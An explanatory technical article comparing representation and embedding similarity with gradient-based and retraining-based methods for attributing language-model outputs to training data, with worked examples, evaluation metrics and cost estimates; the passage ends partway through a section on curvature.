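# Representation and embedding similarity as baselines for training-data attribution

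## What does it mean to attribute an output to training data?

Training-data attribution scores the examples in a model's training set by how much each one contributed to a given output. Researchers use the scores to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned data, trace a fact back to the documents the model learned it from, and pick data for further training. The methods that need the least computation rank training examples by their similarity to the input, which takes minutes. Those that need the most train many thousands of networks, each on a different part of the data. Researchers disagree about how well similarity can substitute for this retraining.

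A language model predicts what text comes next, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on documents about invented functions. Each function returns the same value for every input; f7, for instance, always returns v7. The researchers added the function names and values to the model's vocabulary as new symbols, so nothing in its earlier training could help it predict the values. They then prompted the model with "The output of f7(67) is", which it should continue with v7.

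One document in the training set is a cheat sheet on f7, with a table of inputs and results and a line of code. It gives the value v7 several times but never contains the phrase "the output of" or uses 67 as an input. Another document is a single line about a different function, g7, written in exactly the form of the prompt and ending in v7. This line looks far more like the query, but it contains no information about f7. If the cheat sheet is the only document on f7, deleting it leaves the model without a source for its answer. (This follows from how Yu and colleagues built the data; they did not delete documents and retrain here.) When they ranked documents by how close the model's internal vectors were to those of the query, the look-alike lines ranked above the real sources in almost every comparison. Standard gradient-based scores did no better than chance at telling the two apart, so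 the result shows that resemblance can mislead, but not that the alternatives are reliable.

### Losses, gradients and vectors

A training example is one item in the data a model learned from, such as a document or an instruction with its answer. A query is an input together with the output whose sources one wants to find.

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers usually written θ. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, L, which measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.9 gives about 0.11.

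The gradient of the loss, ∇L, has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other, and most of the methods below build on that fact. Even when Yu and colleagues computed gradients for only a small set of add-on parameters, each document's gradient had 129.9 million entries.

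A network also produces vectors simply by reading. It processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a hidden state, a vector for each token. An embedding, as the word is used here, is a single vector for a whole text from a separate model that its makers trained to place related texts near one another. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

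Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a dot product of 50 and lengths of 5 and 10, so their cosine is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1. The cosine has its highest value, 1, when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and it is 0 when they are perpendicular.

### Counterfactual influence

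Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the question behind attribution as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change without this training point? Counterfactual influence is the size of that change, or of the change from adding an example. For a training example z and a query q, with the loss as the measure of behaviour,

influence of z on q = L(q, θ trained without z) − L(q, θ trained on everything)

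A positive value means that z helped, since the model does worse on q without it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls such examples proponents and those with negative values opponents.

Computing the first term on the right exactly requires retraining the model without z. Ranking the whole training set this way takes one run per example, or 270,000 runs for a fine-tuning collection of 270,000 items, a size that occurs in the literature. Even one run per example is not enough, because training starts from random values and shuffles the data. Two runs on identical data therefore give different models, and a single example's effect can be smaller than that difference. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the quantity of interest as an average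 over the randomness of training.

Near copies also pose a conceptual difficulty. Pruthi and colleagues point out that if the data contain several near copies of an example, deleting one probably changes nothing, though together the copies matter a great deal. Some versions of the invented-function data have fifty documents per function. In those versions, the cheat sheet on f7 is just as informative as it would be with fewer documents, but its individual counterfactual influence is probably close to zero.

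### The rival methods

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. Instead of deleting z, one gives it a slightly larger weight ε in the training loss and works out how the best parameters would shift. Koh and Liang took the answer from robust statistics: per unit of ε, the parameters move by −H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying by the query's gradient turns this movement into a change in the query's loss. With the sign set so that positive means helpful, the score is

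I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Deleting z from a training set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the formula predicts that the query's loss will rise by I(z, q)/n. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks z's effect in directions where the other examples strongly constrain the parameters, which makes the curvature high, and enlarges the effect where they constrain the parameters only weakly.

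Koh and Liang tested the predictions on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predictions closely matched the results of actual leave-one-out retraining. The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training has reached it. Large networks meet neither condition, and Bae and colleagues call the link to the counterfactual "tenuous" in such networks. Model size is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that LoRIF, a more compressed method, has reached 70 billion. Such work never computes H exactly. One common approximation, which recurs in the experiments on language models, is EK-FAC.

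Gradient similarity omits H and scores an example by the dot product ∇L(q) · ∇L(z), or by the cosine of the two gradients. The dot product favours examples with large gradients, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that a few outliers can score highly for this reason alone. The cosine removes the effect of gradient size, including any real information it carried.

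TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, follows the training run itself. In its ideal form it adds up how much the query's loss fell at every step that used z, and the totals for all training examples then sum exactly to the fall in the query's loss over the whole run. Since nobody wants to replay a training run for each query, the practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and sums gradient dot products, weighting each by the learning rate η (the step size) at that point:

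TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ)

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network with a simpler model, logistic regression on the network's own gradients. Statisticians have long had a good formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. TRAK compresses each gradient by a random projection, then applies this formula, which includes a correction that serves as H⁻¹. It needs only a few trained models. On one image benchmark and one language benchmark, it was as accurate as retraining-based attribution with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation.

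LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) is a method for choosing fine-tuning data and is related to TracIn. It first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the candidates. For each candidate, it then computes the update that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would make, compresses that update to 8,192 numbers, and takes its cosine with the gradient of a few examples of the target task. LESS uses the cosine because short answers produce larger gradients, so with the dot product it picked too many short examples and performed markedly worse.

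Datamodels, by contrast, rely on retraining. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from a list of ones and zeros recording which training images were present. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using these weights made the prediction wrong. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts, accurate but too computationally demanding for anything large.

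Similarity methods compare vector representations of training examples and the query, without using loss gradients or retraining. Representation similarity (RepSim) takes these vectors from the hidden states of the model under study, while embedding similarity takes them from a separate embedding model. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) write that gradient methods approximate the effect of including an example, whereas representation methods assume that an example is influential if it lies close to the query in some feature space. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) list similarity under "Others", after four families of methods that are all derived in some way from the training process.

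### Two ways of testing a score

Retraining tests compare attribution scores with the outputs of models retrained on different data. The most common summary is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced by Park and colleagues. To compute it, one draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the query. The attribution method predicts each output by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs.

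Suppose there are only four training examples: A, the cheat sheet on f7; B, a second page on f7; C, an unrelated page; and D, the look-alike line. A gradient method scores them 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a similarity method scores them 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. We retrain the model on four random subsets of two examples each, which gives four models. The output is a model's log-odds for the right answer, where higher means more confident. All the numbers are invented.

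| Subset | Output after retraining (rank) | Sum of gradient scores (rank) | Sum of similarity scores (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2.1 (1) | 8 (1) | 0.8 (3) |
| B, C | 1.4 (2) | 4 (3) | 0.7 (4) |
| A, D | 0.9 (3) | 5 (2) | 1.4 (1) |
| C, D | −0.5 (4) | 1 (4) | 1.3 (2) |

If there are no ties, Spearman's correlation over m subsets is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's predicted and true ranks. The gradient method's ranks differ from the true ones by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² = 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The similarity method's ranks differ by 2 for every subset, so Σd² = 16 and the LDS is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6.

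Four subsets are far too few, since a random ordering of four reaches an LDS of 0.8 or higher one time in six. Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 models are needed. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each at least five times to average out the randomness. Because only rank order counts and all subsets have the same size, multiplying every score by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the LDS unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter that cosines are on a different scale from losses. But the LDS also depends on summing scores over each subset, and nothing in how cosines are computed guarantees that these sums are meaningful.

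The removal test evaluates only the top of the ranking. One deletes the highest-scoring examples for a query, retrains the model, and measures how much the prediction changes. Bae and colleagues ran it on test items that the full model classified correctly and counted how often the retrained models misclassified them. The test comes closer than the LDS to measuring what most users want from attribution, which is a short list of examples that mattered, but it requires new training runs for every query and method.

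Label-based tests avoid retraining because researchers choose in advance which examples should rank high. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by each image's influence on its own loss. They expected mislabelled images to rank high because these are outliers, whose loss falls mainly from training on the images themselves. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions, which were too computationally demanding to apply beyond the network's last layer. Other such tests check whether the top examples share the query's class or state the fact that the query asks about.

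A label-based test is valid only if the label marks the influential examples. Koh and Liang found training images of a 7 that made their model less likely to recognise another 7, so a test that rewards shared class would count these harmful images as successes. The invented-function benchmark also uses labels, but they are unusually trustworthy because the fact appears only in the marked documents.

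### Similarity as explanation

Researchers were explaining neural networks by their nearest training cases before anyone applied influence functions to deep learning. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, trace the version that uses hidden states to Caruana and colleagues in 1999. Caruana and colleagues' network predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. To explain a prediction, they measured the Euclidean distance between the new patient's hidden-layer activations and those of every patient in the training set, then presented the closest cases. They reported no detailed results on how well this worked and no user trials. In the same year, a group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also combined networks with nearest-neighbour search, but compared input features, weighted by their importance to the network. Keane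 and Kenny consider the Korean work more complete, though later reviews mostly cite Caruana.

An explanation of this kind describes how the trained network treats this patient much as it treats those earlier ones. The description can be true, and useful to a doctor, even if removing the earlier patients from the training data would not have changed the prediction. Attribution researchers adopted the procedure and began to judge it by whether removing the examples it identifies would change the prediction, a standard that the original proposal did not include.

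Similarity became the usual baseline partly because its results look right. Park and colleagues grant that such heuristics are often "qualitatively compelling", but warn that judging attributions by eye is subjective and unreliable. Schoenegger and Roth cite several earlier studies that successfully used similarity scores as proxies for gradient scores, for fact tracing and other tasks. Similarity is also easy to compute. Hidden states need one forward pass per example, with no gradients or Hessian, and embeddings do not require access to the model under study. For 500 documents and 200 queries on a single graphics processor, Yu and colleagues needed two to three minutes to run RepSim, and nearly three hours to compute EK-FAC together with the plain gradient scores. At 5,000 documents, RepSim took about seven minutes, while the gradient job, which now also produced scores for individual tokens,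 took 39 hours.

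## How is similarity between a query and a training example computed?

RepSim and embedding similarity follow the same procedure. A network processes each training example once and produces a vector for every token. A pooling rule reduces these to a single vector, e(z) for the example z, which goes into storage. The query goes through the same steps to give e(q), and sorting the training examples by how close e(z) lies to e(q) gives the ranking. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, write the score as a dot product:

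score(q, z) = e(q) · e(z)

Gradient methods have the same form, with a gradient (often corrected for curvature) in place of e. Similarity methods differ mostly in how they produce e, and published recipes for this vary a good deal.

### Layer and pooling

Most methods take e from the network's final hidden layer, which produces the last vector before the output layer makes a prediction. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which studies text classifiers, calls this the penultimate layer. In a language model, the output layer scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with a fixed vector for that token, so two texts with nearly the same final state get nearly the same prediction. Two texts with similar states at an earlier layer may get different predictions, because later layers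 can still separate them. However, the final state is used to predict a single token, and it may contain less information about a text's topic than the middle layers do.

In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole document. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, therefore use the last token alone, arguing that its final-layer state gathers the meaning needed to predict the next word. Schoenegger and Roth also call this version RepSim. Using only the last token makes the score sensitive to how a text ends. If every training example ends with the same end-of-text marker, all the stored vectors come from the same token in much the same situation, and the differences between documents may be small.

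Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens. It depends less on the ending, but it gives early tokens, which carry little context, as much weight as late ones. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, use a compromise from earlier work on turning language models into embedding models. In a text of L tokens with final-layer states h₁ to h_L, token i gets a weight proportional to its position:

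e = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Ivison and colleagues compared these rules by using each to pick 10,000 fine-tuning examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven benchmarks. They then fine-tuned the open model Llama 2 7B once on each selection. The average benchmark score was 46.4 with position weights, 45.8 with a plain mean and 45.4 with the last token. With only one run per selection, differences this small could be noise. Sun and colleagues also tried several designs and chose the plain mean. There is no standard method, so two papers that report results for "hidden-state similarity" may have tested different things.

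The same experiment varied which part of each example was embedded. Using only the prompt gave 43.2, and using only the response gave 45.1, although many responses in the pool contain little more than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Using the whole example did best. Including the response also matters for attribution because two training examples may ask the same question and give opposite answers. With the prompt alone, they get identical vectors, even though one probably pushed the model towards its output and the other away from it. The query needs the same treatment as the training data. If it stops just before the answer while the training examples include theirs, last-token pooling compares a state that precedes an answer with states that follow one.

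Schoenegger and Roth also test vectors that describe attention, the mechanism by which a network moves information between tokens. For each layer, they build a table of how much information each token receives from every other token. They keep the table's 128 largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns, and join the values from all layers into one vector. A 32-layer model yields 4,096 numbers per document. These numbers describe the overall structure of the information flow but not the words involved, so two documents on unrelated subjects can have similar vectors.

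### Cosine, dot product and distance

Pezeshkpour and colleagues define three measures of closeness: the dot product, the cosine and the Euclidean distance. They negate the distance so that higher means closer. Suppose the query's vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and there are three training examples.

| Training vector | Length | Dot product with query | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
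| A = (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| B = (12, 5) | 13 | 56 | 0.86 | 9.1 |
| C = (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

The dot product ranks B first, the cosine ranks C first, and the distance ranks A first. B has the highest dot product because it is long, even though its direction is the furthest from the query's. An exact copy of the query in the training data would score 5 × 5 = 25, less than half of B's score. Under the dot product, a document can therefore fail to be its own nearest neighbour, and a few long vectors can rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

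Dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance rank training examples identically when every vector has length 1, since the squared distance is then 2 − 2cos(u, v). Many language models rescale the final hidden state just before the output layer, which evens out the lengths to some extent. Mean pooling makes them uneven again, because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the average of vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine is the usual choice for hidden states, and tests based on class labels have tended to favour it.

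### Crowded directions

Hidden states from unrelated texts often have high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy, meaning that the vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. There is no single accepted cause. One explanation is that common words are likely and most rare words unlikely in almost any context, and a component shared by all hidden states can encode this for the output layer. Another is that a few of each vector's thousands of entries take very large values on nearly every input and dominate the cosine.

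Centring subtracts the average training vector, m, from every vector, which removes the part they share. Suppose m is (10, 0) and the query is (10, 1). One training example, at (10, −0.5), is close to the average, and another, at (10, 4), differs from the average in the same direction as the query, but by more. Their plain cosines with the query are 0.99 and 0.96. After centring, the query becomes (0, 1) and the examples become (0, −0.5) and (0, 4), so the cosines are −1 and 1 and the ranking reverses. When m is large, plain cosine tends to rank examples close to the average above those that differ from it in the same way as the query.

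With the dot product, the bias runs differently. Write the query as m + q′ and a training example as m + z′, where q′ and z′ are what remains after centring. Then

(m + q′) · (m + z′) = m·m + m·q′ + m·z′ + q′·z′

The first two terms are the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on m·z′ + q′·z′. The term m·z′ is the same for every query. If m is large, this term can dominate, and every query then retrieves much the same documents. Centring leaves only q′·z′.

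Schoenegger and Roth centre their vectors before comparing the nearest neighbours that different methods find, so that the neighbourhoods reflect relative position and not a shared offset. Ivison and colleagues take cosines of the pooled states without centring them. Centring makes attribution scores depend on the whole training set, because the mean m is computed over it. Adding a large batch of mathematics problems moves the mean and changes the scores of documents unrelated to mathematics.

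### Several queries

The behaviour to explain often appears in many queries, so each training example has several scores that need to be combined. Averaging them favours examples that are moderately close to all the queries, while taking the highest score favours examples that are very close to one. Neither method is wrong in general, but averaging caused a problem when Ivison and colleagues chose data for several tasks at once. Similarities to grade-school maths problems were consistently higher than similarities to open-ended chat requests, so the maths scores dominated the average and few suitable examples were chosen for the chat task.

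They preferred a round-robin, which goes through the queries in turn and selects the closest remaining example to each until the list is full. With several tasks, an example's score for a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's queries, and the selection rotates through the tasks. When they selected 326,000 examples, this gave an average benchmark score of 50.9, against 47.9 for averaging across tasks. With vectors from a separate embedding model called GTR, the scores were 48.0 and 44.9 respectively. Sun and colleagues solve the problem of scale by ranking all training examples for each query and giving each example its best rank for any query, so that a first place for a chat query counts as much as a first place for a maths query.

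### Embeddings from another model

Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed embedding similarity with Sentence-BERT, an early model built for comparing texts. Sun and colleagues used GTE-Small, which has only 30 million parameters and was trained on search, classification, clustering and entailment data. In 2026, Schoenegger and Roth chose Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each have about eight billion parameters and do well on a standard benchmark for embedding models.

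An embedder is trained to produce one useful vector per text, so the user does not have to choose a pooling method. But its scores contain no information about the model under study. If two models were trained on the same documents and only one learned a fact, the embedder would give both the same list of sources for the same query and output.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. Such models tend to pick up a shortcut and answer yes when the two sentences share many words. For queries on which the model wrongly answered yes, the researchers retrieved the nearest training pairs and measured how many words the two sentences in each pair shared. The average overlap was 0.56 for the top match by cosine between the fine-tuned model's own vectors, 0.38 for the top match using vectors from Sentence-BERT, a separate model,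 and 0.40 for randomly chosen pairs. Only the fine-tuned model's vectors reflected the shortcut. Because this test is label-based, it doesn't show whether the high-overlap pairs caused the errors.

Schoenegger and Roth also inspected individual cases. On maths and code data, the Nemotron embedder usually found neighbours related to the query in subject, whereas RepSim often found neighbours that shared only the layout of the response, such as a bare block of code. The cases were few and deliberately chosen because two methods agreed or disagreed strongly, so they illustrate a possible difference but don't measure it.

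Using the model's own states may matter less for choosing training data. Ivison and colleagues used each of eight models to select training data for eight models, and found that a model did not reliably do better on data it had selected itself. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, averaged 67.8 on its own selection and 70.4 on data selected by the older Llama 2 7B. But selecting data that is useful to almost any model is a different task from finding the data that made a particular model give a particular answer.

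### Computation and storage

By a common estimate, which Ivison and colleagues use, a forward pass takes 2N arithmetic operations per token for a model with N parameters. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, for a total of 6N. For an eight-billion-parameter model and a document of 2,048 tokens, computing a hidden state takes about 33 trillion operations and computing a gradient takes about 98 trillion.

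A factor of three doesn't explain why gradient methods took hours in the invented-function experiments while RepSim took minutes. Much of the remaining difference comes from what these methods add, such as the curvature estimate in influence functions. LESS, in the form that Ivison and colleagues tested, computes gradients at three checkpoints, which brings its computation to 18N per token, nine times that of a forward pass. They did not run it on their full pool of 5.8 million examples because it exceeded their budget. Software also contributes to the gap, since Sun and colleagues report that the official LESS code handles one example at a time, whereas forward passes are easy to run in large batches. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 hours on a single H100 graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over several, to compute vectors for 4.8 million examples, about 15 per second. By the same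 estimate, GTE-Small, a small embedder, needs less than a two-hundredth of the computation of a forward pass through an eight-billion-parameter model.

For storage, the gap between a hidden state and a full gradient is enormous. The table assumes two bytes per number.

| Stored for each example | Numbers per example | A million examples |
|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small embedding | 384 | 0.8 GB |
| Hidden state with 4,096 entries | 4,096 | 8.2 GB |
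| Gradient compressed as in LESS | 8,192 | 16 GB |
| Full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 16 million GB |

One full gradient takes 16 GB, about twice as much as the hidden-state vectors of a million documents. Compressing the gradients removes most of this difference, but it loses some accuracy and still requires computing each full gradient first. Pooling hidden states also saves space, since keeping a separate one for every token of a million 500-token documents would take about 4,000 GB.

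Once the vectors exist, new queries take very little time. In 2021, using a six-year-old graphics processor, Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured less than 0.0001 seconds per query for similarity, compared with about five minutes for influence functions over the top five layers of BERT. They estimated that all 1,821 test sentences in their sentiment data would take 0.2 seconds with similarity and six days with these influence functions. Influence functions restricted to the last layer took under 0.01 seconds per query, so most of the gap comes from the number of parameters the gradients covered.

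### Finding the nearest vectors

Comparing a query with a million vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about eight billion operations. Running even a 20-token query through an eight-billion-parameter model takes about forty times as many. At this scale, computing every score and sorting the results is enough. Ivison and colleagues computed their scores on ordinary processors in under an hour.

Embeddings of pre-training data can take up a lot of storage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model designed to retrieve similar training data for any group of tokens it generates. It was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Splitting a corpus of that size into 512-token passages would give 2.6 billion vectors, which would take up about 22,000 GB at 4,096 numbers per vector.

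Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids comparing the query with every training example. A common method first groups the stored vectors into clusters and computes a central vector for each. With a million vectors in 1,000 clusters, the search compares the query with the 1,000 centres, picks the ten closest clusters, and compares the query with only the roughly 10,000 vectors inside them. This takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. The search misses any true neighbour in the other 990 clusters. Searching more clusters reduces such misses but slows the search. Another method links each vector to some of its neighbours in advance. The search starts at one vector and repeatedly moves to a linked vector that is closer to the query, stopping when none is closer.

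Compression works with either method. One scheme cuts each 4,096-number vector into 256 pieces of 16 numbers and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a list of 256 typical pieces. Each piece then needs one byte, so the vector shrinks from 8,192 bytes to 256 and the 22,000 GB collection to about 700 GB. The distances become approximate, so they are usually recomputed exactly for the best few hundred candidates.

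These shortcuts suit a user who wants to look at the ten closest documents. They are less suitable for evaluation because the linear datamodeling score requires comparing the query with every vector in each random subset, including distant ones.

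## What does similarity leave out of the formula for influence?

In the last layer of a network, a few lines of algebra are enough to compare similarity with gradient scores exactly. The layer multiplies the final hidden state h by a matrix of weights W, which gives one score per class, or per possible next token in a language model: s = Wh. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so

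L = log Σₖ exp(sₖ) − s_correct

If one score s_c rises slightly, the first term rises at the rate p_c, the probability of class c. The second term matters only if c is the correct class, and then it lowers the loss at the rate 1. Let y be a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The loss changes with s_c at the rate p_c − y_c, which is the model's prediction error for that class. Each score is a sum of the entries of h, each times its own weight, so the rate for a single weight is the error times the matching entry of h. For all the weights together,

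∇L = (p − y)hᵀ

Now take a query q and a training example z, and mark z's quantities with a prime. Because every entry of a gradient is an error times an entry of the hidden state, the dot product of the two gradients splits into two factors:

∇L(q) · ∇L(z) = (h · h′) × ((p − y) · (p′ − y′))

Pruthi and colleagues use this split to save time, since two short dot products take much less computation than one long one. The first factor is the RepSim score in its dot-product form. RepSim leaves out the second factor, which compares the model's prediction errors on the two examples.

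### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes. The query has hidden state h = (1, 0) and belongs to class 1. The model predicts p = (0.8, 0.2) for it, so its error is (0.8, 0.2) − (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0.2). Example A is identical to the query. Example B has the same hidden state but belongs to class 2. Example C belongs to class 1 but is less similar to the query, and the model is undecided about it.

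| Example | h′ | Class | p′ | Error p′ − y′ | Cosine of h and h′ | Error factor | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, −0.8) | 1 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A training step of size 0.1 on A lowers the query's loss by about 0.008, a step on C lowers it by about 0.012, and a step on B raises it by about 0.03. Cosine similarity does not distinguish A, which helps, from B, which hurts, and it ranks C last although C helps most. C helps more than A because the model still has more to learn from it, so a step on C moves the weights further.

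Gradient cosine recovers only part of what is missing. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) shows that in this setting it equals the cosine of the two errors times the cosine of the two hidden states. With two classes, the errors always point in the same or opposite directions, so gradient cosine gives A, B and C the scores 1, −1 and 0.6. It identifies B as harmful but still ranks C below A, because it ignores the size of the errors. Ignoring size also has an advantage, since outliers with very large gradients dominated the plain dot-product rankings in the paper's experiments.

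The two factors also carry different information. When Hanawa and colleagues ranked examples by the cosine of the errors alone, the top example belonged to the query's subclass (a cat among animals, say) only about as often as it would by chance. The errors indicate which class an example pushes the model towards, but the hidden state is needed to find the examples within that class that resemble the query.

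### No direction for harm

Gradient scores range from helpful through irrelevant to harmful. Similarity scores measure only how alike examples are, and the harmful examples are not the least similar. B, the most harmful of the three, ties for the highest similarity score.

A training example can also help the query when their cosine is negative. For instance, an example D with h′ = (−1, 0), class 2 and p′ = (0.2, 0.8) has a cosine of −1 with the query, the lowest possible. Its error is (0.2, −0.2), so the error factor is −0.08, and the product of the cosine and the error factor is 0.08. D helps the query exactly as much as an identical copy does, because learning that the opposite input belongs to the opposite class moves the weights in the same direction. In many image classifiers, the cosine never falls below 0 because the final hidden states have no negative entries.

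With more than two classes, the labels alone do not determine the sign of the error factor. Hanawa and colleagues point out that it is never negative for two examples of the same class and can be negative for examples of different classes. It can also be positive for examples of different classes, such as when the model wrongly gives a third class 80% of the probability on both examples and splits the rest evenly. Their errors are then (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, −0.9, 0.8), and the error factor is 0.46. Training on either example lowers the third class's score, which improves the prediction on the other example.

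To compare gradient rankings with similarity rankings, Schoenegger and Roth order gradient scores from most helpful to most harmful, instead of by absolute size. They assume that training on similar examples is more likely to lower the loss than training on unrelated ones. This is reasonable on average, but it puts a similar but harmful example like B at the top of the similarity ranking and the bottom of the gradient ranking. Unrelated examples are at the bottom of the similarity ranking but in the middle of the gradient ranking. The rankings therefore disagree partly because the scores measure different things.

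### Language models and earlier layers

Most of a language model's parameters belong to linear layers, which multiply an input by a matrix as the last layer does. Let a_t be such a layer's input at token t of the query, and let δ_t be the rate at which the query's loss changes with the layer's output there. In the last layer, δ_t is the prediction error p − y. In earlier layers, it is that error carried back through the layers above. Yu and colleagues write the layer's gradient as a sum of δ_t a_tᵀ over tokens, so the dot product with a training document's gradient is, up to a constant, a sum over pairs of tokens:

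Σₜ Σₛ (a_t · a′_s)(δ_t · δ′_s)

A full gradient score adds these sums over all layers. The dot product of two mean-pooled final hidden states equals the last layer's sum with every error factor set to 1, divided by the number of token pairs. It therefore gives token pairs from which the model learned nothing the same weight as any other pair.

Last-token pooling keeps only the pair formed by the two final tokens. The last token of a training document has no next token to predict, so its position adds nothing to the gradient in any layer unless the training run joins documents end to end. Its hidden state may still summarise the document well.

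In the last layer, the error factor tends to be large when the same token follows both positions and the model's predictions are uncertain at both. When the next tokens differ and the two predictions barely overlap, the factor is close to zero, however similar the hidden states are. Including this factor would lower the ranking of many documents that share only the query's style, but not that of the look-alike line about g7 in the invented-function data. That line also ends in v7, so its error points the same way as the query's and it scores well on both factors.

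The error factor also depends on when one measures it. Yu and colleagues show that the cross-entropy gradient for a token with probability p equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds loss, −log(p/(1 − p)). The cross-entropy gradient is therefore half the log-odds gradient when p is 0.5, and a hundredth of it when p is 0.99. By the end of training, a model may predict the sentence it learned a fact from with near certainty, so a score computed from the final parameters gives that sentence almost no weight. Setting the error factor to 1, as similarity does, could then be better than using the finished model's error factor. Yu and colleagues still use gradients, but they take them from the log-odds loss.

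Training also changes the earlier layers, and the final hidden state contains no record of how. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, found that the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different test texts in a small news classifier rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. They argue that the last layer handles logic that many examples share, so individual examples get large scores there that mostly cancel out. When they retrained without the training texts that last-layer TracIn scored as most harmful to a prediction, the prediction for the correct class got slightly worse instead of better. It improved when they used first-layer scores.

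That first layer is a table with one vector per word, so the factor a_t · a′_s is 1 if the two words are identical and 0 otherwise. f7 therefore matches only f7, which could in principle separate the cheat sheet from the look-alike line. However, *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the explanation by cancellation. It proves that adding parameters with strong cancellation can improve influence estimates, and concludes that cancellation is an unreliable guide for choosing a layer.

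### Curvature and redundancy

Influence functions put the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. For a binary classifier with a single linear layer, this replaces h · h′ with hᵀH⁻¹h′ and leaves the errors unchanged. K-FAC, the approximation that EK-FAC builds on, extends the idea to every layer by correcting the activations and the errors separately.

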